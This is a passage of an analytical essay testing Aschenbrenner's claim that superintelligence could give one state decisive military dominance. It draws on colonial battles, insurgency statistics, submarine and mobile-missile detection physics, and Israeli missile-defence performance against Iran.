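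### Four battles between unequal armies

By the late nineteenth century, European armies had machine guns, modern artillery, and rifles that loaded quickly from the back. Four African battles show how much difference these weapons made. The figures are rounded, and historians' estimates of African strength and losses vary widely.

| Battle | European-led force | African force | European-led dead | African dead |
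|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isandlwana, 1879 | 1,800 | 20,000 | 1,300 | 1,000–3,000 |
| Rorke's Drift, 1879 | 150 | 3,000–4,000 | 17 | over 350 |
| Adwa, 1896 | 17,000 | 100,000 | 6,000–7,000 | 4,000–7,000 |
| Omdurman, 1898 | 26,000 | 50,000 | about 50 | about 11,000 |

Omdurman comes closest to Aschenbrenner's picture. A British and Egyptian army under Herbert Kitchener fought the forces of the Mahdist state, which ruled Sudan, outside the state's capital. Most of the Mahdists carried spears and swords, though thousands had rifles. They charged across open ground in daylight against machine guns, artillery and gunboats on the Nile, and few got close enough to fight. More than 200 of them died for every soldier Kitchener lost.

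The victory depended on more than guns. Kitchener's campaign took two and a half years, largely because his engineers had to build a railway across the desert to supply it. The Mahdists also made his task easier by attacking in daylight over open ground. They would have had a better chance at night or in the streets of the city, where machine guns would have been less effective.

The two battles of 1879 took place within about a day and ten miles of each other, during the British invasion of the Zulu kingdom. The British infantry carried the same modern rifle in both, and most of the Zulus had spears. At Isandlwana the British commander had taken half his force elsewhere, and the troops he left behind had not fortified their camp or formed a tight line. The Zulus surrounded and destroyed them. At Rorke's Drift a much smaller garrison built walls from maize sacks and biscuit boxes and held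 out all night.

The rifles therefore helped soldiers behind a barricade much more than soldiers spread out in the open. Biddle found the same interaction between weapons and skill in the Gulf War, where the technology gap was far smaller. Still, the Zulus' victory only delayed their defeat. Britain sent reinforcements, and less than six months later it destroyed the Zulu army at Ulundi, losing about a dozen men. A rich state can lose a battle and try again, but a state attempting to disarm a nuclear power would have to succeed the first time.

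Ethiopia won at Adwa mainly because it had closed much of the gap in weapons. Emperor Menelik II had spent years buying modern rifles and artillery from European dealers and governments, including Italy, which later invaded Ethiopia. Most of his soldiers had guns. He also had about six times as many men as the Italians, whose brigades lost contact with one another during a night march with poor maps. Ethiopia kept its independence for another 40 years.

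Menelik could buy weapons he couldn't make because several European countries were competing for influence and profit. A state behind in AI could likewise buy good AI models, or weapons designed by them, if a third country would sell them. It could not do so if only one state had superintelligence and kept it to itself. Menelik needed years to arm his soldiers, so even with several suppliers, the buyer would have to act early.

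The gap had reopened by October 1935, when Italy invaded Ethiopia again with aircraft, mustard gas and hundreds of thousands of troops. Italy took the capital in seven months.

### How much historians attribute to technology

In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), the classic technological explanation of colonial conquest, Daniel Headrick argues that nineteenth-century inventions made such conquests cheap enough to be worth attempting. Steamboats carried guns up rivers, quinine let Europeans survive malaria, and fast-loading rifles let small forces beat large ones. In *Power over Peoples* (2010), he puts more weight on the environment. A technology that gave Europeans control of a coast or river could be nearly useless in mountains or forest, and their advantages often faded as opponents adapted.

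In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), Philip Hoffman attributes Europe's lead in weapons to centuries of war among its rulers, who spent heavily on guns, warships and fortresses and quickly copied one another's improvements. Other parts of the world also had gunpowder, but he argues that they lacked this combination. China, for example, often fought nomads on horseback, against whom early guns were not very effective.

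In Hoffman's account, the copying that put Europe ahead of other continents also kept the leading European powers fairly close to one another. If the United States and China resemble two competing European states more than Britain and the Zulus, each would usually copy the other's advances before the gap became extreme. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on AI research moving too fast for such copying to keep up.

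In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), J. C. Sharman rejects much of the technological explanation for European expansion. He argues that Europeans had no general military superiority over the major Asian and African powers between about 1500 and 1800. Europeans sent small expeditions, relied on local allies, and often traded only with the permission of much stronger rulers. When the English East India Company went to war with the Mughal empire in the 1680s, it lost and had to pay a fine. Sharman attributes European conquests in the Americas mostly to disease and native allies.

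Much of this dispute disappears once we separate the periods. Sharman is persuasive about Asia before 1800, when technology gaps were small, and Headrick's best evidence comes from the nineteenth century, when they were large. Omdurman would be very hard to explain without machine guns and artillery. The late nineteenth century therefore gives Aschenbrenner much better evidence than the conquistadors do that a big enough gap can settle a battle. But Sharman also points out that European states lost almost all their colonies in the twentieth century, when their weapons were better than ever, so superior weapons can't have been enough to keep an empire.

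### Why armies began losing to insurgents

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, measure this change across 286 insurgencies fought between 1800 and 2005, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths and rebels who used guerrilla tactics. They count a war as a government win if the government destroyed the rebels or ended the war without political concessions. The great powers won nearly 81% of these wars before the First World War and 40% afterwards. Other states won 80% before and 33% afterwards.

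Lyall and Wilson argue that mechanisation made armies worse at fighting insurgents. Until the First World War, armies got much of their food and fodder from nearby villages by buying, requisitioning or looting it. This was often brutal, but soldiers learned the local languages and feuds, and found people who would inform on rebels. A mechanised army brings its fuel, spare parts and food from abroad. It has fewer soldiers on foot and keeps many of them on large, isolated bases, so it struggles to tell guerrillas from farmers. As a result, it punishes the wrong people and drives them to join the rebels.

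The clearest test compares modern armies with one another. Lyall and Wilson sorted 167 insurgencies since 1918 into four groups by the number of soldiers per armoured vehicle in the government's army. Moving from the least to the most mechanised group lowered a government's estimated chance of winning by half, after allowing for factors such as terrain and type of government. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 89%.

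Other causes seem to matter at least as much. A government's estimated chance of winning fell by 87% when rebels had both foreign aid and a refuge across the border, and by 59% when the government was a foreign occupier. Mountains made no clear difference. Economic and military power helped governments win before 1918, but Lyall and Wilson find no clear benefit afterwards. This weakens the case that a huge advantage in output and weapons would bring control of a population.

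The evidence that governments began to lose more often is stronger than the evidence that mechanisation was the cause. Armies mechanised during the same decades in which nationalism spread, cheap automatic rifles became common and rival superpowers armed each other's enemies. Comparing armies within the modern period removes only part of this problem. Highly mechanised states may also take on harder wars, or distant ones where defeat would do them little harm. The exact percentages deserve little trust, because mechanisation on its own predicts outcomes poorly and some of the estimated ranges include reductions of more than 100%, which is impossible for a probability.

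Colonial armies also won some of their earlier victories by killing or starving the population, as Germany did to the Herero in what is now Namibia from 1904. Lyall and Wilson say their list probably misses nineteenth-century rebellions in which the government destroyed the rebels' whole society. A government willing to do that has less need for informers. How well a superintelligent state could control a conquered country would therefore depend partly on how many people it was prepared to kill.

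### Battles, armies and populations

A stronger side can aim to win battles, destroy an enemy state's forces, or govern the enemy's population. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the next.

| War | Won most battles? | Destroyed the state's forces? | Governed the population? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and the Zulus, 1879 | yes | yes, in six months | yes, after years of Zulu civil war |
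| Italy and Ethiopia, 1895–96 | no | no | no |
| Britain and Sudan, 1896–98 | yes | yes, in under three years | yes, until 1956 |
| Italy and Ethiopia, 1935–41 | yes | yes, in seven months | only partly |
| United States in Vietnam, 1965–73 | yes | no | no |
| United States in Afghanistan, 2001–21 | yes | yes, in about two months | no |
| United States in Iraq, 2003–11 | yes | yes, in weeks | with great difficulty |

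In Iraq, American forces took Baghdad three weeks after the invasion began, then fought insurgents for years. Violence fell sharply only in 2007–08, when the United States sent more troops and many Sunni tribes changed sides. American aircraft and small ground teams toppled the Taliban in 2001, but Afghan allies supplied most of the soldiers, much as the Aztecs' neighbours had for Cortés. The Taliban, who had a refuge in Pakistan, recovered and retook Kabul in August 2021 as the last American troops were leaving.

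The American failure in Vietnam was different because both guerrillas and a hostile state contributed to it. The United States never invaded North Vietnam, partly because it feared war with China or the Soviet Union. South Vietnam fell in 1975 to North Vietnam's conventional army, which had tanks, two years after American troops had left. Lyall and Wilson note that within South Vietnam, officials usually judged villages guarded by marines on foot more reliable than similar ones guarded by mechanised Army units.

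These wars are strong evidence that an extreme technology gap lets the stronger side win most battles. They are also evidence that it can usually destroy a state's conventional forces, provided the weaker side can't buy modern weapons and has no powerful protector. They are much weaker evidence that it can govern a hostile population without losing more lives and money than it will accept.

Insurgencies don't contradict Aschenbrenner's main military claim, because it doesn't require governing anyone. The Taliban could not have stopped the United States from destroying any building in Afghanistan. But if the leading state wanted lasting dominance, it would have to stop the defeated state from rebuilding its weapons or developing its own superintelligence. It could threaten to attack again or send inspectors, but its task would become more like governing as it needed to control more.

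None of the weaker sides in the table could destroy the stronger side's cities, so these wars say nothing directly about nuclear retaliation.

### Robot soldiers and total surveillance

A supporter of Aschenbrenner could reply that insurgents won because human armies lacked information, patience and manpower, and that superintelligence would supply all three. Aschenbrenner expects that a dictator with superintelligence could police his people with millions of robots that would never mutiny, have AI assess every citizen for dissent, and expose disloyalty with nearly perfect lie detection. He is writing about rulers and their own citizens, but an occupier could try the same methods.

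Robots could do much to solve the problem that Lyall and Wilson describe. Mechanised armies lack information partly because they have few soldiers on foot, and most of those soldiers don't speak the language. Every robot could speak the local dialect, remember every face and stay in the same village for years. Commanders would also have less reason to keep robots than soldiers on a protected base, because losing a robot costs only money. But robots could make the problem worse if the leader used them as armies have used tanks, to cover more ground while having less contact with residents.

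The leader could eventually build enough robots to occupy even a very large country. A common American military guideline calls for at least 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants, or about 28 million for a country with China's population, which is more than any human army could provide. Factories making ten million robots a year could reach that number in less than three years, or sooner if each robot could replace several soldiers by working day and night.

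Surveillance has already had some success. In Xinjiang, the Chinese government combined cameras, phone checks and DNA records with mass detention, and reported no terrorist attacks for years after early 2017. But it had ruled the region for decades and had many police and officials there before it added the technology. An invader would have to install its sensors among people who could smash them, stop carrying phones and send messages by hand. Small drones might make up for some of this. Nobody knows whether nearly perfect lie detection is possible.

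Reducing an occupier's casualties might prolong an occupation less than one might expect. From 2015 to 2020 the United States lost fewer than 25 soldiers a year in Afghanistan, and it still decided to leave. Governments also give up because an occupation costs money and no longer seems to serve a purpose. The cost would matter less to very rich states with robot armies, but they would still have to want something from the occupied country.

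Foreign support would be harder to remove. Even if robots could search every house in an occupied country, they might not be able to follow rebels into a neighbouring one. If that neighbour still had working nuclear weapons, the leader might hesitate to attack it, as the United States hesitated to invade North Vietnam. If the leader could disarm every nuclear power, it could close these refuges too. The reply is therefore stronger if the leader has already disarmed any nuclear power that would protect the country it is trying to hold.

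## Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Silos stay in known places, but submarines at sea and missiles on trucks survive by hiding. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find nearly all of them.

### How a 99% success can fail

The earlier formula gives only the average number of warheads that get through. Suppose an attacker destroys 99% of a country's 1,000 warheads, and the attacker's defences stop 90% of the ten that remain. On average, one warhead gets through.

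If an average of one warhead would arrive, there is a good chance that none will and a good chance that several will. If each of 1,000 warheads independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. To cut this to 5% with the same defences, the attacker would have to destroy 99.95% of the arsenal before launch.

The warheads on a submarine survive or sink together. If ten submarines carry 100 warheads each and the attacker has a 99% chance of sinking each submarine, an average of one warhead still arrives, but the attacker will probably suffer no retaliation at all. If it misses one submarine, though, about ten warheads get through. One miss may also make others more likely, because a decoy that fools the attacker's sensors once could fool them ten times.

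| What survives or sinks together | Chance that any warhead arrives | Average number arriving if any do |
|---|---|---|
| Each warhead separately | 63% | 1.6 |
| Each submarine, with 100 warheads | 10% | 10 |
| The whole fleet, with 1,000 warheads | 1% | 100 |

A planner has the least reason to trust the 99% chance of escaping unharmed in the bottom row, though that case may look the most tempting to an attacker. If a single assumption about the sensors is wrong, the whole fleet would survive.

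### Listening for submarines

Radio waves, radar and most light fade quickly in seawater, so navies mainly search for submarines by sound. A ship using passive sonar only listens, which reveals the direction of a noise but usually not its distance. Active sonar sends out a pulse and picks up the echo, so it can detect even a silent submarine. Pimpale puts the range of low-frequency active sonar at roughly 50 to 100 kilometres, but a submarine can detect the pulse from much farther away and leave.

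The US Navy tracked Soviet submarines very well during the Cold War. In deep water, layers of different temperature and pressure can trap sound and carry it for hundreds of miles. The Navy laid microphones on the seabed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where many Soviet submarines had to pass, and sent its own submarines to follow them. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet as saying "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were", though the Navy never had to test this in a war. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the advantage was never enough for a disarming strike.

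Submarines have become much quieter since then. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic. American missile submarines can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean and rely on the size of that area for protection. Russia and China keep most of theirs in "bastions", seas close to home that they can guard with aircraft, warships and mines. An attacker has less water to search there, but its ships are in more danger.

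Even a search with perfect sensors takes longer than one might expect. A ship can sweep an area in parallel strips, like someone mowing a lawn, and be certain to find anything that stays still. A moving submarine may slip into a strip that the ship has already covered. If one full sweep takes time *T*, the chance of having found the submarine after time *t* is roughly:

1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)

Reaching a 95% chance of finding a submarine takes three times as long as a single sweep, and reaching 99% takes more than four times as long. If there are ten submarines, reaching a 95% chance of finding them all takes more than five times as long as a single sweep. The searcher must also track those it finds early while it looks for the rest.

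### What better analysis can recover

AI could learn what waves, whales and cargo ships sound like in a particular place and remove much of that noise from a recording. It could also combine recordings from many sensors before deciding whether a submarine is present. Stefanick says this method finds weaker signals than judging each sensor's recording separately, but requires sending far more data through the network. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, concludes that AI applied to passive sonar is the only new technology in the debate that can improve detection. He expects gradual gains, and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

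Better software still has to balance missed submarines against false alarms. If a network makes a million decisions an hour and only one in 10,000 is a false alarm, its operators receive 100 false alarms an hour while looking for perhaps ten submarines. They can make the software less sensitive, but then it misses faint sounds. Stefanick points out that above a certain density of false alarms, which varies by system, tracking software can fail even with unlimited computing power.

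Finding submarines by sound depends as much on sensors as on software. When sound spreads evenly in all directions, doubling the distance cuts its intensity to a quarter. A simple detector then needs about 16 times as long to pick up a steady noise, and the submarine may have moved on by then. The navy can instead use about four times as many microphones, or put them closer. Better software can improve on the simple detector, but it can't recover a sound that is indistinguishable from the background.

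A superintelligent system might find submarines in old recordings that today's software has missed. It would do best against noisy submarines near existing sensors and worst against quiet ones far out at sea.

### Magnetism, wakes and lasers

A submarine also disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, leaves a wake and reflects light. The table separates the limits physics imposes on each detection method from those that money or research could ease.

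| Method | Physical limit | What money or research could change |
|---|---|---|
| Passive sonar | faint sounds disappear into background noise | more microphones, placed closer; better software |
| Active sonar | the pulse gives away the searcher | more transmitters, including ones the searcher can afford to lose |
| Magnetic sensors | the signal falls with the cube of distance | greater sensitivity and many more sensors |
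| Radar satellites that look for wakes | a slow, deep submarine barely disturbs the surface; sea ice hides it | constant coverage; better models of ordinary waves |
| Lidar (laser pulses) | water absorbs light; clouds and ice block it | more satellites; somewhat greater depth |

Magnetic detection has a limited range because the effects of a magnet's two opposite poles nearly cancel from far away, so its field fades faster than light or sound. A sensor ten times as sensitive works at only 2.15 times the distance. According to Pimpale, ordinary magnetic sensors detect a submarine from a few hundred metres, but in 2017 China developed a superconducting sensor that could reach six kilometres.

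At that range, one sensor covers 113 square kilometres. Covering 30 million square kilometres of ocean at once would take about 265,000 sensors with no overlap, or about 57,000 if they were ten times as sensitive. Both numbers are enormous for today's navies, but not for a country that makes millions of drones a year. The cube law therefore doesn't rule out a magnetic network, but whoever built one would have to pay for the sensors and keep them powered, in place and in contact for months while the defender looks for them.

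*Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, an MIT undergraduate thesis, notes that even with more sensitive magnetic sensors, operators still have to tell a submarine from natural changes in the magnetic field. It concludes that better sensors are unlikely to destabilise deterrence. Pruet and colleagues are more worried. Their table of possible scientific disruptions includes the large-scale deployment of quantum magnetometers, which use quantum effects to measure very weak magnetic fields. They suggest that AI might discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make such sensors easier to use at sea, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. The table lists areas where some progress seems likely in the next few decades, but doesn't estimate how likely any of these disruptions is.

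Pimpale made the boldest current case for finding submarines in June 2026. He argues for using radar and lidar satellites, which he thinks only cost has held back. Lidar can reach about 200 metres down, which he says is within the normal operating depths of nuclear submarines. According to *Non acoustic Sub Detection Primer*, some people expect lidar to reach 500 metres.

In his longer version, Pimpale describes several methods as having hard physical limits, which undermines the claim that cost is the only obstacle. For example, clouds often cover the Yellow Sea, which China uses as a bastion. He replies that an attacker can wait for good weather. But if each of ten submarines independently had an even chance of being under clear sky, all ten would be exposed at once only about one time in 1,000. The attacker would do better to find them one at a time and follow each until it had found them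 all. Stefanick adds that there is no public evidence that radar can reliably find slow, deep submarines in the open ocean.

### Keeping hold of a submarine

A detection is useful for only a short time. A submarine moving at five knots could be anywhere in a circle of about 270 square kilometres after an hour, or 155,000 after a day. Pimpale gives the lethal range of a one-megaton nuclear depth charge as 2.25 miles, an area of about 41 square kilometres. Covering the submarine's circle would take at least seven of these weapons after an hour and nearly 3,800 after a day, but only a few after half an hour. An attacker with fast missiles therefore needs a recent position for every submarine, though it doesn't need to track them continuously.

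The simplest way to get fresh positions is to follow each submarine from port, which avoids the search. The follower must be at least as fast as the submarine, quiet at that speed, and able to keep going for a patrol that lasts months. The United States had 96 attack submarines for this and other work in 1985 but only 50 in 2022. Pimpale expects underwater drones to make up for the shortage once AI can steer them reliably. Stefanick doubts they will in the next decade or two, because most lack the endurance and have to send signals that could reveal them. Pimpale suggests giving the drones small nuclear power sources, which he thinks might take a year or more to develop.

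An attacker could also try to attach a beacon to a submarine's hull. But the defender could detect any signal strong enough for the attacker to detect from far away, and underwater robots can already inspect hulls.

The defender can hunt the followers. A missile submarine can sail past friendly sensors on purpose, drawing its follower within their range, a tactic called "delousing". The same sensors make a random search dangerous for the searcher. Let *a* be the rate at which the defender's sensors find a hunter, and *b* the rate at which the hunter finds a submarine. The chance that the defender finds the hunter first is:

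*a* / (*a* + *b*)

If the defender is three times as fast, it wins 75% of these contests. If ten hunters each had to find a different submarine without being caught, all ten would succeed about once in a million attempts. An attacker with cheap drones could send hundreds after each submarine and accept heavy losses, but the defender would then know that somebody was hunting its whole fleet.

An attacker might avoid much of this by stealing information. Pimpale notes that the United States tapped several Soviet naval cables during the Cold War. A superintelligence that could read a rival's patrol orders would know roughly where to look, however quiet the submarines were. A navy could reduce the danger by letting captains choose their own routes and keep those routes off the network.

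### Whether even the quietest submarines could be found

Aschenbrenner claimed that even the quietest submarines could be located. Academics were debating a milder version of this claim well before his essay. In "The New Era of Counterforce" (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that technology was making nuclear arsenals easier to destroy, with greater accuracy threatening silos. According to Pimpale, they also expected better acoustic sensors, analysis of large amounts of data and underwater drones to help those hunting submarines, but didn't analyse these technologies in depth.

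Stefanick did, and reached the opposite conclusion. He expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, mainly because a navy can install new sensors more easily in its own waters than in an enemy's. Cote (2019) observes that people have repeatedly feared, or hoped, that new technology would make the oceans transparent. He thinks the current fears are unfounded too, at least for American submarines. A panel at the Australian National University disagreed in 2020, judging it at least likely that the oceans would become transparent in most circumstances by the 2050s. *Quantum sensors and vulnerable submarines* (2017) quotes the panel's report in a later addition.

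In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former American arms control officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire discuss what it would mean for nuclear submarines if future AI made the oceans transparent.

These forecasts don't settle Aschenbrenner's claim, because they mostly assume that research continues at roughly its usual pace. Stefanick explicitly assumes that the United States, China and Russia will improve their sensors in parallel. A leading country with superintelligence might make 20 years of progress in the time its rival made two. Stefanick's argument that defenders adapt in time would then be much weaker. His points about background noise and false alarms would still hold, since they don't depend on how fast anyone does research.

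Finding even a very quiet submarine seems physically possible, since an attacker could in principle put so many sensors in the ocean that some would be close to it. Aschenbrenner's claim is therefore plausible for a leader that has years to build and deploy a huge sensor network, but much less plausible for one that has only better software. Pimpale estimates that the leader could build the necessary surveillance in two to four years, and that a new submarine would take at least five to seven years even if AI did most of the design. If both estimates are right, the defender couldn't replace its fleet in time and would have to protect its existing submarines with decoys, noise and sabotage of the network.

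The task would also differ by country. A retired American naval intelligence officer testified in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines weren't loud enough for the Navy to be highly certain of finding them when a crisis began. But the United States would at least know which seas to search, while China would have to search whole oceans. *Statement for the Record* (Erickson, 2026) describes China's ability to hunt submarines as improving near home but much more limited beyond the first island chain, the line of islands that includes Japan and Taiwan. Sea ice could hide Russian and American submarines from both radar and lidar satellites.

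### Missiles on trucks

Mobile launchers are much easier to detect than submarines. They are large trucks on roads, and radar satellites can already image moving objects of that size at night and through clouds. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that looking for launchers suits AI well, because satellites collect more images than analysts can examine. China has also paraded many of its launchers through Beijing, which gives developers pictures to train models on. The United States has no intercontinental missiles on trucks, so China would not need to find any in an attack on it.

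Today a launcher can hide whenever a satellite is due. Radar satellites pass over a given region about every 30 minutes, according to Pimpale. In that time a launcher moving at 50 kilometres an hour can cover 25 kilometres, so it needs shelters no more than 25 kilometres apart. With ten times as many satellites, evenly spaced, the gap would shrink to three minutes and the shelters would have to be no more than 2.5 kilometres apart. With constant coverage, a launcher couldn't move between shelters unseen. An attacker could also add cheap dummy satellites to make crews hide more often. None of this requires new physics, and both the United States and China are already working towards constant coverage. The first American satellites for this purpose are due to launch in 2028.

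The attacker must also distinguish launchers from other trucks. Suppose its software recognises 99% of launchers and the defender has 100. The chance of missing at least one is 63%, if the errors are independent. If the software also mistakes 1% of 50,000 ordinary heavy trucks for launchers, the attacker has 500 false targets. The attacker could avoid many such errors by following every launcher from its garrison, but would lose track if several similar trucks entered the same tunnel and left by different exits. A missed launcher is less dangerous to the attacker than a missed submarine, because each launcher carries only one missile.

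At first, a defender can cheaply turn a road into a covered tunnel, using metal mesh to block radar, much as the mesh in a microwave oven's door blocks microwaves, and opaque cloth to block cameras. Pimpale suggests that the attacker could then use satellite lasers to detect exhaust gas seeping out of the tunnel, though nobody has shown that this works on a single truck from orbit. The defender could send decoy trucks through the tunnel. It could also seal the tunnel and filter the exhaust, or run the launchers on electric rails, but both would be expensive. By then, it would have replaced a cheap force that could use any road with an expensive fixed network that an attacker could bomb.

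Mountains are a more durable obstacle, because radar satellites look sideways and leave shadows in deep valleys. Satellites viewing from several angles can cover most of these shadows. A defender can also jam the radar, although the jamming signal reveals its source. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that in a crisis a state could attack the satellites themselves, which would open gaps in coverage but might provoke the war the state was trying to prevent.

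Pimpale and Lalwani both draw on a 2025 paper by Thomas MacDonald for these countermeasures and agree that many are simple. Pimpale estimates that mesh and cloth would take weeks to months to put up, far less time than the attacker would need to build its satellites. But he doubts that governments would cover civilian roads before a crisis, because mesh would block phone and satellite navigation signals. He expects them to build a few hundred miles of tunnels on remote government land instead.

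The defender would have less warning if the attacker hid its radar in an internet satellite network. Starlink, SpaceX's network, already covers most of the world and can receive weak signals, but its satellites can't send out strong radar pulses. Pimpale suggests that the United States could secretly add this ability to the next generation of satellites, or produce the pulses some other way and use Starlink to pick up the echoes. China could do the same with its planned Qianfan network. A rival that planned to cover its roads only after seeing a new radar constellation might therefore start too late.

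## Stopping retaliation by missile defence, small drones and cyber attack

An attacker that failed to find every submarine and truck could still escape retaliation by shooting down the missiles, sabotaging them before launch, or disabling the computers and radios that carry the launch order. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make all three possible. He gives a real example only for missile defence, saying that Israel and its allies intercepted "99%" of 300 missiles when Iran attacked Israel in April 2024.

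### Iran's missiles and Israel's defences

Most of those 300 weapons were slow drones, and aircraft shot down essentially all of them. Fetter and Wright (2025), in *Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?*, estimate that Iran also tried to fire 110 to 130 ballistic missiles, about half of which malfunctioned. Of the 50 to 70 that threatened Israel, nine or ten hit. If the defences engaged all of these 50 to 70 missiles, they stopped 80% to 87% of them. The 99% figure came from an Israeli military spokesperson and probably includes the drones and the missiles that malfunctioned.

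The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) estimates an even lower rate, 60% to 80%, because perhaps ten more missiles got through but landed too far from their targets to be counted. Steve Fetter worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.

Iran did much better in October 2024. It left out the drones, used newer missiles and aimed about half of them at one air base, Nevatim. The share of missiles that failed on their own fell from about 50% to about 10%, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time*. A companion piece, *A Firstful of Interceptors*, counts about 45 impacts and estimates that the defences stopped 80% of the missiles heading for the Tel Aviv area but only 65% at Nevatim. The defences at Nevatim may have been overwhelmed, or Israel may have let some missiles fall on a large, open base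 to save interceptors for the cities.

Iran fired many more missiles in the wars of June 2025 and February to April 2026. Israel's own figures come from CTech's *Israel stopped 86% of missiles and 99% of drones in Iran conflict* and The New Arab's *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles?* (2026). Interceptor counts come from CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory* and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In the table, THAAD and the Standard Missiles (SM) are American, while Arrow and David's Sling are Israeli.

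| Attack | Ballistic missiles fired | Share stopped | Interceptors used, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 110–130 | 80–87%, or 60–80% | unknown |
| October 2024 | about 200 | at most 80–86% around Tel Aviv | 30 that work in space, plus others |
| June 2025 | about 550 | 86% (Israeli figure) | over 150 THAAD, about 80 SM-3, plus Israeli ones |
| February–April 2026 | about 650 | about 92% (Israeli figure, to 27 March) | over 200 THAAD, over 100 SM-3 and SM-6, under 100 Arrow, about 90 David's Sling |

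In both later wars, the share of missiles getting through rose as the fighting went on, which the averages don't show. In June 2025, 8% of Iranian missiles got through in the first week, 16% in the second half of the war and 25% on the last day, according to figures from JINSA, an American security institute, reported by Iran International. In 2026, JINSA says, the share that hit populated areas rose from 3% in the first two weeks to about 27% between 13 and 22 March. Most of that rise came from cluster warheads, which scatter small bombs high above the ground. Israel reportedly chose not to intercept some of these warheads.

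Israel had reason to economise on interceptors. The United States used roughly half of its THAAD interceptors defending Israel in 2026, and Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, puts the remaining stock at about 250. Robot factories could end such a shortage. But Iran also found ways within weeks to get more missiles through, despite having far worse technology than its opponents. A nuclear power would have had decades to prepare ways of getting past missile defences, and would need far fewer hits.

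### What more interceptors can fix

Suppose each interceptor has a chance *k* of destroying its target, and each shot succeeds or fails independently of the others. The share of warheads that survive *n* shots each is:

(1 − *k*)^*n*

Fetter and Wright calculate from Israel's overall success rate that, if it fired two interceptors at each missile, each interceptor worked 55% to 60% of the time. At 60%, 16% of warheads would get past two interceptors, 1% past five, and about one in 10,000 past ten. Firing ten interceptors at each of 1,000 warheads would give about a 90% chance of stopping them all. Aschenbrenner's thousands of interceptors per missile would be far more than enough.

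The trouble is that interceptors can all fail for the same reason. They might share a design flaw, or the radar might send every one of them after a decoy. The American Physical Society warns that firing more interceptors doesn't help in such cases. If *c* is the chance of a failure that defeats every shot at a warhead, the chance that the warhead gets through becomes:

*c* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *k*)^*n*

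The table uses a *k* of 60% and compares independent shots with shots that have a 5% chance of a shared failure.

| Shots per warhead | Leakage if shots are independent | Leakage with a 5% shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 43% |
| 2 | 16% | 20% |
| 5 | 1% | 6% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 5% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 5% |

If a defence has a 5% chance of missing each of 1,000 warheads, an average of 50 get through, however many interceptors the factories make. If the misses would all come from one mistake that affects every warhead, there is instead a 5% chance that all 1,000 get through.

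Extra interceptors would help more against some decoys than others. If a missile releases ten balloons that look exactly like its warhead, the defence can shoot at all 11 objects. That takes 11 times as many interceptors, which an industrial explosion might supply. But the attacker can also disguise the warhead as something harmless, such as a piece of the spent rocket. If the defence decides that the object isn't worth a shot, more interceptors make no difference unless there are enough to shoot at every piece of debris. If the warhead is inside a big balloon, an interceptor can burst the balloon and miss the warhead.

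### Warheads from another continent

Iran's missiles flew between 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres at about three kilometres a second, and probably carried no decoys. An intercontinental missile's warhead travels 10,000 kilometres or more at over seven kilometres a second. The American Physical Society describes three periods in which a defence can try to stop it:

- **Boost, three to five minutes.** The rocket is still burning, so it is bright, easy to see and has not yet released any decoys. An interceptor on land, at sea or on an aircraft must usually start within about 500 kilometres of the point where it will hit the missile, and less than a minute after sensors detect the launch.
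- **Midcourse, 20 to 30 minutes.** The warhead coasts through space, which gives the defence the most time. But there is no air to slow anything down, so a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead.
- **Re-entry, less than a minute.** Air strips away the light decoys, but only in about the last ten seconds. An interceptor must already be close to the target, so each site can protect only a small area.

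Israel is easier to defend in this last period because its populated area is about the size of Delaware. The United States is 470 times as large as Israel.

Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the only system that now protects the continental United States from intercontinental missiles, has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Interceptors hit the target in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and 2024. The tests were easier than a war would be, because only two used targets that flew like intercontinental missiles, and in every successful test the organisers chose a time when sunlight would make the target stand out. As of 2021, no test had included complex decoys. The plan is to fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead, so one missile with ten convincing decoys could use up the whole stock.

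Approaching objects appear to an interceptor's sensor only as points of light until a few seconds before impact, which leaves little time to correct a mistake. The defence must therefore rely on radars to pick out the warhead, and nuclear explosions in space could blind those radars.

The American Physical Society concludes that American defences against even a small North Korean attack will probably remain poor until about 2040. It did not study Russian or Chinese missiles, which it expects to be harder to stop. It also did not consider superintelligence, so its date is weak evidence about Aschenbrenner's scenario. Its points about speed and decoys are more relevant, because they would apply to any defence.

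Superintelligence might well learn to see through decoys, since no law of physics guarantees that a decoy will fool every sensor. A balloon is much lighter than a warhead, so the same push would move it more, and a network of sensors could watch each object from several directions. But the leader could not test its sensors against decoys its rival had kept secret, and a mistake about those decoys would affect every interceptor, so adding more would not fix it.

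### Golden Dome

Hitting missiles during boost would avoid most decoys. Much of Russia and China is too far from any safe place to put an interceptor on land or at sea, so the interceptors would have to be in orbit. A satellite in low orbit passes out of range within minutes, so most of the interceptors would be over the wrong part of the world at any moment. The American Physical Society estimates that keeping one interceptor in range of a single missile at a single site would take many hundreds, or even thousands. If a country fired 100 missiles together from one region, the defence would need about 100 times as many, or tens to hundreds of thousands.

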